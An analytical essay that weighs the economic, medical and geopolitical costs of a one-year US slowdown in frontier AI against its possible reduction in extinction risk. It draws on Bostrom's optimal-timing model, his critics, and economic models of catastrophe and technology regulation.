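Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years, and each year is equally valuable. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the future, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average. Avoiding that risk would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. A real delay loses more than this if people face other extinction risks while they wait, as in Binder's condition for when to stop waiting.

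The break-even risk depends on how many future people there might be. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies at least 10 quadrillion future lives. If humanity instead lasts another 1,000 years on average, with 130 million births a year, there would be 130 billion.

| Who counts | Break-even rise in extinction risk, in percentage points |
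|---|---|
| US citizens only | 0.0056 |
| Everyone alive, each foreigner as a tenth of a citizen | 0.0017 |
| Everyone alive, lives valued by national income | 0.0014 |
| Everyone alive, equally | 0.00024 |
| Everyone alive and 130 billion future people | 0.000014 |
| Everyone alive and 10 quadrillion future people | 0.0000000002 |

All the figures assume that speed's only effect is to make the debt crisis one percentage point less likely. Over a billion years, a decade of lower consumption in one country hardly matters unless it changes the chance of a permanent disaster. Someone who cares mainly about future generations therefore has little reason to favour speed because of debt, but could still favour it because a rival might otherwise impose lasting tyranny, or because faster progress might shorten a dangerous period.

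### Bostrom's case for speed

The strongest case for speed comes from counting only people alive now. This is a version of the person-affecting view, which leaves out people who will exist only if we make certain choices. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Here the condition is ageing and disease, which he says kill most of the 170,000 people who die every day. A heart patient might accept a serious risk of dying in surgery because refusing it means a slower but more certain death.

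Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence could develop medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If building it now carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

The highest value of x is about 97%. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today, the limit rises to 98.6%. If medicine adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the limit falls to 33%.

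These limits show only when life expectancy rises, which doesn't settle how much risk people should accept. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. The limit also depends on how much people value the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's formula lowers the 97% limit to 44%, because most of the extra centuries then count for almost nothing. Jones found that longer lives could justify a far larger risk than extra income could.

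### How long people alive today should wait

The 97% limit compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In his basic model, it is best to launch once the AI risk has fallen to:

**(yearly death rate now − death rate after AI) ÷ (yearly death rate now + yearly rate of safety progress)**

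A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5%, the formula gives (2.5% − 0.07%) ÷ (2.5% + 10.5%), or about 19%. Someone who thinks the risk is already lower than 19% should want an immediate launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a wide range of assumptions, including these:

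| Share of remaining risk that research removes each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

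The longest delays come when the risk is high and research reduces it steadily at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if research is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

The choice of whose lives to count greatly affects how long to wait. In the earlier example of Binder's condition, waiting nearly 30 years was best for humanity's survival. With the same 20% AI risk and the same research, people who care only about their own lives should wait eight months, because each year they face a 2.5% chance of dying rather than a 0.1% chance of extinction. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which sets out the condition, Binder warns that selfish people who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than humanity as a whole.

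However, Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. At a constant 2.5% a year, 200 million people would die in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of humanity. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so relatively few will die in the next few years. At 0.8%, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The correct wait on these inputs is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because today's population would die at a faster rate as it aged.

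The same correction lowers the break-even risk for a one-year delay. If the initial risk is 10%, the delay has to remove about 2.2 percentage points of risk to break even at Bostrom's death rate, but only about 0.6 points at the actual rate. Even the lower figure is more than 2,000 times the break-even risk for the debt crisis when everyone alive counts equally. If a year's delay postponed the end of ageing by a year, that year's deaths would be a serious reason to hurry.

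### Why the case rests on health

Bostrom's calculation doesn't include national debt or national rank. He notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but treats that as outside his paper's scope. A politician who wants to outgrow the national debt therefore can't use the 97% figure without arguing that developing AI faster will also cure ageing.

The case would weaken if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident they would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence by 50 years, because people would face less risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten. Specialised AI might bring such treatments sooner, though he expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to keep death rates from falling quickly.

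His argument can favor a pause after developers build AGI and before they release it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system. In his scenarios, research during the pause removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next year, and then slows down. That removes nearly half of the risk within 1.3 years. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20%, and research removes 5% of the risk a year until developers build AGI. The best pause is then about nine months. If developers could build AGI immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years, which would still bring the launch forward by 3.7 years.

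Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed. Gan found that an earlier pause worked better under most of his assumptions. Bostrom's plan also requires developers to stop just when releasing the system would be most profitable.

Safety tests could help developers decide when to launch. Bostrom adds imperfect tests to the five-year scenario, with the initial risk unknown. This delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Developers launch sooner if tests go well and later if they go badly, which a fixed date doesn't allow. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

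### Who should want to hurry

Some people alive today have more reason to hurry than others. In the example of Binder's condition, the first year of research makes success 2.5% more likely in relative terms. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying during that year should want to launch now, while a 20-year-old with a 0.1% chance should want to wait. Bostrom thinks people who are poor or miserable also have more reason to hurry, because they have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore prefer a shorter delay.

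Some might put the young first because the old have already had a full life. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which the medicine he imagines would cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, so they evidently still valued their time highly. But we can't infer from their answers whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own.

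### The criticisms and Bostrom's replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to Bostrom's exclusion of future generations. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, and Häggström thinks that considering only existing people lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions while distancing himself from them. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not "on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he adds that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but sees it as one part of a more complex view and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies.

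That is a fair defence of the research, but one reader pointed out that the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without restating the moral assumption behind it. Bostrom answered that the assumption is in the subtitle, which refers to "existing people". The reader replied that existing people also care about what happens after they die.

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that a sum of healthy years leaves out those wishes. Bostrom says love for children favours a later launch, but love for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He concedes that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis.

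Nobody knows how strong that wish is. One commenter argues that falling birth rates and weak climate policy suggest most people care little about distant generations, and cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. Bostrom adds that governments often burden future generations with large debts to pay for today's consumption. His critic answers that people may care less about future generations than about themselves and still not be indifferent to extinction. The critic's argument is stronger, because even a modest concern for future generations would lower the acceptable risk.

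Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom answers a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that a patient can find it useful to know the odds of surgery and still make the final decision. The comparison fails for humanity because people who refused superintelligence, unlike a patient who refuses surgery, would still face the same risk as everyone else.

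Another commenter points out that some failures could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If a tenth of failures led to 1,400 years of misery, as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the 97% limit would fall to 88%, or to 49% if every failure led to such misery. Bostrom notes that failures could also be milder, because a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive. A person-affecting case for speed therefore needs estimates of how people would live after a failure as well as how many would die.

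Readers also ask why Bostrom gives so little attention to longevity research and cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. He agrees that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but says longevity research has been slow so far and very few people have signed up for cryonics. The objection still has some force for governments, which could fund much more research on ageing during a slowdown.

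### Whether extinction always outweighs national harm

When the number of people is finite, a national gain can justify a small increase in extinction risk, although advocates of caution sometimes argue that no gain can because extinction is so much worse than any national loss. If everyone alive counts equally, raising extinction risk by 0.0001 percentage points has an expected toll of 8,000 people. Making the debt crisis one percentage point less likely is worth 19,000 lives, so it would justify that increase.

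The claim that preventing extinction always takes priority therefore depends on counting an enormous number of future people, which makes even tiny probabilities decisive. Suppose an adviser asks a government for $1 trillion to fund a project with a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. Spent elsewhere at $10 million per life, the same money could save 100,000 people for certain. If only people alive today count, the project saves 80 lives on average, so the money would do far more good elsewhere. If 10 quadrillion future people count too, the project saves 100 million lives on average, so the government should fund it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

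Most people would reject the adviser's proposal, and nobody could check whether the chance was 1 in 100 million or zero. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking literally Bostrom's calculation about a millionth of a percentage point. So he distrusts Bostrom's arithmetic as a guide to policy whether or not it includes the distant future.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. This can be dangerous if many people do it, because a thousand decisions that each add 0.001 percentage points of risk add about one point in total. Governments could instead set a limit on the total risk from AI and count each decision against it. The objection also has little force against a slowdown that removes a tenth of a point or more. People buy insurance against dangers of that size, and such a reduction carries great weight even in the citizens-only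 sum.

Tiny probabilities of catastrophe can also be a reason to develop AI faster. A debt crisis might slightly raise the chance of a nuclear war, or weaken a country's defences against a pandemic that could kill everyone. Someone who lets a minute risk from AI override every national concern has to count these risks too, and has no reliable way to tell which is larger.

Doubts about the distant future weaken the claim further. Humanity might die out from another cause, or future lives might be much worse than we hope. We may also have no duty to bring more people into existence, even if their lives would be good. These doubts can reduce the weight of future generations to zero. They don't affect the eight billion deaths in the present, so the break-even risk for everyone alive stays the same.

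People in need today have a more direct complaint. A patient who dies because a slowdown delayed a cure loses as much as someone killed by AI, and pointing to quadrillions of future people is a poor answer to the patient's family. A government that slows AI development therefore owes such patients a serious effort to find treatments by other means, including wider use of existing AI. A worker who loses a job in a debt crisis also has a claim on the government, which it can usually meet with money. But a policy would help neither the patient nor the worker if it raised everyone's risk of death, including theirs, by more than the harm it prevented could justify.

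## Work the whole comparison for a one-year slowdown

Suppose the United States delays frontier AI by one year, beyond any delays that laboratories have already adopted. For its residents, a debt crisis becomes more likely, faster growth and better medicine come later, and a rival has a better chance of winning. The table below converts each of these harms into an equivalent risk of death, using only assumed inputs and valuing a life at $10 million and a year's consumption at $56,000.

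| Cost of the slowdown | Assumed effect | Assumed size of the loss | Equivalent risk of death, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt crisis | Chance rises by 5 points | 10% of consumption for ten years, equivalent to a 0.56% risk of death | 0.03 |
| Later growth | A ten-year boom that adds one point a year to growth starts a year late | 1% of consumption for ten years, equivalent to a 0.056% risk of death | 0.06 |
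| Later medical advances | AI halves a yearly death rate of 1%, but a year late | 0.5% of people die who would have lived through that year | 0.50 |
| Rival's victory | Chance rises by 5 points | A tenth as bad as extinction | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **1.1** |

The slowdown pays if it cuts extinction risk by more than about 1.1 percentage points, or 1 in 90.

Debt and growth, which dominate the political argument for speed, make up less than a tenth of the total. Assuming a 5-point rise in the chance of a debt crisis already favors speed, because a year's delay adds at most about two points to the debt ratio. If an American crisis also shortened lives by 1.1 years, the gap seen after past defaults, the debt entry would rise from 0.03 to about 0.17.

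The medical entry counts every death equally, but most people who die in a given year are old. If the patients AI could have saved would have lived another 12 years on average, while the average American has 40 left, the entry falls from 0.50 to 0.15 and the total to about 0.7. The entry falls further if doctors can get some of the same treatments from existing AI. Someone who expects AI to end nearly all deaths from disease and ageing should instead enter almost one point.

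### How far a slowdown might cut extinction risk

The leader's extra safety work protects people only if the leader's AI is the one that wins. If a rival's AI would be as dangerous as the leader's is at full speed, the effect of the slowdown is:

**Fall in extinction risk = leader's chance of winning after the slowdown × fall in the risk from the leader's own AI**

Suppose a one-year pause lowers the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 75%, and the total risk is 10%. Under Gan's hazard pattern, the pause lowers the risk from the leader's AI by 3.8 percentage points if safety research is half as productive as his scenario assumes, and by 0.8 points if it is a tenth as productive. Because the leader has only a 75% chance of winning, the expected reductions are 2.8 and 0.6 points. The slowdown is clearly worthwhile in the first case but not in the second.

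The slowdown breaks even if research is about 18% as productive as the scenario assumes, or about 37% as productive if only half of all losses of control would end in extinction. Without a measurement of how productive the research is, a reader with middling views on everything else can't get a firm answer from the table.

Readers with other views can put in their own numbers. In the table below, research "works well" if it is half as productive as in Gan's scenario and "works poorly" if it is a tenth as productive.

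| Case | Cost of the slowdown, in points | Fall in extinction risk if research works well | Fall if research works poorly | Does the slowdown pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, total risk 10% | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 | Only if research works well |
| Sceptic, total risk 0.1%, same gains from AI | 1.1 | 0.03 | Under 0.01 | No |
| Sceptic, total risk 0.1%, modest gains from AI | 0.11 | 0.03 | Under 0.01 | No |
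| Pessimist, total risk 75% | 2.8 | 11 | 1.7 | Only if research works well |
| Main case, but a rival's win costs far more | 10.6 | 2.3 | 0.5 | No |
| Main case, everyone alive counts equally | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.6 | Yes if research works well, narrowly no if it works poorly |

With a total risk of 0.1%, the slowdown would do more harm than good even if it removed all of the risk. The sceptic with modest expectations assumes that AI adds half a percentage point to growth, lowers the death rate by a twentieth and makes a debt crisis one percentage point less likely. For this sceptic, a rival's victory is only 0.5% as bad as extinction. They still reject the slowdown, but its estimated harm is a tenth of what it was.

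The pessimist in the table expects AI to add five points to growth and to end nearly all deaths. The slowdown raises the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, and the rival's victory is half as bad as extinction. But if there is a 75% chance that AI kills everyone whoever builds it, there is only a 25% chance that people live to see the growth, the medicine or the rival's rule. The pessimist should therefore count only a quarter of each loss from slowing down, which gives 0.07 for growth, 0.25 for medicine and 2.5 for the rival. The benefits of the slowdown far exceed these losses if research works well. If research works poorly, even someone who puts the total risk at 75% should reject a slowdown that the rival doesn't join.

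An agreement would help the pessimist far more. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if two countries race and 6.7% if both keep to a 24-month pause. If the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the figures are 87% and 26.1%. But over the 24 months, the time the rival would need to catch up with a leader that halted falls from 12 months to less than six. In the model, a review could keep the agreement going only until about month 19, or month 25 if the two countries match each other's safety research. A 24-month pause may therefore depend on matched safety research.

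The table lists the expected harm from a rival's win as "far more" if the slowdown raises the chance of that win by 20 points and the win is half as bad as extinction. That entry is 10 points, equal to the total extinction risk in the main case. If research works well and the other inputs match the main case, the slowdown does more harm than good once the rival entry exceeds about 2.3 points. A 5-point rise in the chance of a rival's win reaches that level if the win is nearly half as bad as extinction.

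Counting everyone alive, rather than only Americans, reduces the estimated loss from the slowdown by only about a third. An American debt crisis adds little to the total when Americans are 4% of the people counted, but a delay in medicine would harm patients everywhere. About 0.8% of humanity dies each year, so halving that rate a year late means a loss of 0.4 points if treatments spread quickly. The table is also based on the assumptions that the boom would raise everyone's consumption in the same proportion and that the average person would find a rival's victory half as bad as an American would. Many people outside the United States may care less than that about which country wins.

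The result therefore depends mainly on the total extinction risk, the productivity of safety research and the harm a rival's win would do. The medical entry can change a close result. The value of a life hardly matters, because it affects only the debt and growth entries. Raising it from $10 million to $13.2 million lowers the total by 0.02 points.

### Large gains and large dangers come together

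Jones warns that the AI that would raise living standards most is also the most likely to threaten human survival. An advocate of speed who used the table to combine a boom that rescues the public finances with the sceptic's 0.1% risk would be overlooking that warning. Jones estimates that 10% growth would require research effort to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. AI systems that could supply that much research would also be hard for people to supervise.

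A matched scenario pairs the gains and the risk that would come from the same AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out modest or transformative. The modest AI has the second sceptic's gains and a 0.1% risk. The transformative AI adds five percentage points to growth, halves the death rate and carries a 20% risk, with the other costs as in the main case. Safety research works well in both scenarios.

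| Scenario | Cost of the slowdown, in points | Fall in extinction risk, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Modest AI | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Transformative AI | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Equal chance of each | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Mismatched: transformative gains, modest risk | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| Mismatched: modest gains, transformative risk | 0.11 | 5.4 |

The slowdown appears to cost more than 40 times its benefit in the first mismatched row and to be well worth its cost in the second. Advocates of caution make the mistake in the second row when they dismiss AI's economic promise as hype but expect AI to become powerful enough to kill everyone. In the matched average, the slowdown's benefit is about four times its cost.

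Someone can still defend an estimate that combines large gains with a small risk, but they need a separate reason for each. They might have evidence that developers can reliably control very capable systems, or a plan to get most of the medical benefit from specialised models. A record of safe chatbots isn't enough, because chatbots haven't produced a boom large enough to rescue the public finances, and their record doesn't show that systems capable of producing one would be safe.

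### Why several catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

The same government has to decide what to spend on pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve each measure whose benefit exceeds its cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this rule can give the wrong answer when the measures are large.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a later date, and each would halve consumption. People with a risk aversion of 2 would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent one of them, but only 60% to prevent both, because each further dollar is harder to give up after the first sacrifice.

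If preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each measure passes the ordinary test, since it is worth 40%. But once people have paid for the first, preventing the second is worth only a third of what they have left, which is less than the 35% it costs. They should therefore prevent just one, though preventing both would still be better than preventing neither.

Many small measures cause the same problem. If each of a large number of catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption to prevent and costs 1.5%, society should prevent only 17 of them when risk aversion is 2, and six when it is 4. Starting with the worst catastrophe can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck construct a case with three catastrophes in which society should prevent the first if it can prevent only one, but the best policy overall is to prevent the second and third and leave the first.

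The economic cost of a one-year slowdown is about 1% of consumption for ten years, which is small enough for the ordinary method to be reliable. The method becomes unreliable if the government also asks people to give up several per cent of consumption for each of debt reduction, rearmament, pandemic defences and AI safety research. The government should then compare whole packages of measures, since a slowdown that is worth its cost alone might not be worth it as part of an expensive package.

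The value of preventing one danger also depends on the others. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 40% to prevent the first catastrophe, but only 33% if the second didn't exist, because the threat of being poorer later makes them more eager to protect what they would have. By the same reasoning, a country that expects a debt crisis should give more weight to lost growth. With a risk aversion of 2, a dollar is worth 23% more to people whose consumption has dropped by 10%, so the growth entry would rise from 0.06 to about 0.07. Other extinction risks have the opposite effect. If there were a 20% chance of nuclear war killing everyone anyway, removing one point of AI risk would lower the total risk of extinction by only 0.8 points.

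*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) extends the analysis to disasters that kill people. It values a life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. At that value, and with risk aversion of 2, an event that kills 5% of the population is as bad as a 26% drop in everyone's consumption. The paper estimates that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption to end the threat of major pandemics, partly because society also faces economic disasters.

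They also warn that the value of a statistical life may not be meaningfully multiplied across a whole population. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 quadrillion, more than 100 times current annual US GDP. No country could pay that, so the exchange rate can't sensibly price the lives of a whole nation.

### Irreversible choices under poor evidence

The main table treats the slowdown as a single decision with fixed probabilities. In practice, people will learn more about AI over time, and they can end a slowdown early but may not be able to undo a dangerous release. Both facts make waiting somewhat more valuable.

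Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) calculates how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back to the old technology. Each industry should adopt the new one when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. Adoption should start slowly and then usually speed up, because people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster.

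In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology can't abandon it. The damage in each industry is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60 years.

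In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster technological progress usually justifies slower adoption. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. It also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. Faster progress justifies faster adoption only when the damage in an industry would be smaller than the output it gets from the new technology. Firms in the model adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until people know more.

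These results support a one-year slowdown less strongly than they first appear to. By the paper's formula, a year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to 19.2%, so a government that only watched for a year would learn very little. The paper also studies the spread of a technology through the economy, while the slowdown considered here delays new AI models and lets existing ones spread. It assumes growth below 4% a year, far less than a transformative boom might bring. Acemoglu and Lensman say their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

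Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that people learn about a technology by building and using more of it, as well as by waiting. Waiting postpones the benefits, while building may do irreversible harm. The company building the technology also knows more than the regulator, and is more willing to take risks because it gains more from success or bears less of the harm.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose with its own information and revises it as evidence arrives. The company can go slower than the cap. If it does so despite its greater appetite for risk, it has probably learned something that would worry everyone else too, so the public gains from its caution.

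Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result across every way the company might learn and every degree of risk-taking their model allows. Of the rules that give the same guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments.

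A review partway through can make a slowdown worthwhile. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a year of safety research would cut extinction risk by 3 points and a 70% chance that it would achieve nothing. The expected cut is 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points lost by slowing down for a year, so a government that had to commit to the full year should refuse. If it can find out after three months whether the research is working, and resume full speed if it isn't, it loses only about 0.27 points when the research fails. The expected result improves from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.4. This assumes that three months is long enough to tell and that the losses build up evenly over the year.

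Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof about the best kind of rule doesn't settle how fast AI should be developed. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Their model also has one regulator and no foreign rival, so a good result isn't guaranteed if a competitor ignores the limit. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight, because continued scaling had taught people a great deal and caused no significant harm.

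### Common errors

People on both sides often compare a total with a marginal effect. An advocate of speed might set the whole $40 trillion debt against a small rise in extinction risk, or an advocate of caution might credit a one-year delay with removing the whole 10% risk. This mistake is recognizable because the figure would be the same for a delay of one month or ten years. In the main case, counting the whole risk makes the slowdown worth 10 points instead of 2.8 or 0.6.

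Double counting is harder to spot because each entry can look reasonable on its own. The losses from a debt crisis overlap with those from the dollar losing its reserve role, and exports lost to a rival may already be part of the growth entry. An advocate of caution would make the same mistake by adding the chance of losing control of AI to the chance of extinction, because much of the extinction risk comes from losing control. The danger that a rival's reckless AI kills everyone should be counted in the extinction risk and not again in the harm from the rival's victory. A useful check is to ask whether preventing one loss would also prevent the other.

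A third error is to give one side's danger a probability and treat the other's as certain, as Musk does when he pairs certain bankruptcy with a "slight" chance of death. The similar claim that "China will win if we pause" raises the rival's chance from 20% to 100%, which makes that entry 8 points instead of 0.5. Advocates of caution make the same error if they assume that a year of safety research is sure to succeed.

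Finally, people overlook less burdensome ways to limit the debt and the risk. If Congress can offset the debt from a year's delay for about $57 billion a year, the cost of the slowdown should include either the extra debt or the taxes and spending cuts needed to offset it, whichever is the smaller burden. Similarly, suppose laboratories could remove 2 of the 3.8 points of risk by moving computing power from customers to safety research without slowing down. The slowdown would then get credit only for the other 1.8 points. With a 75% chance that the leader wins, it would reduce extinction risk by about 1.35 points, barely enough to justify it.
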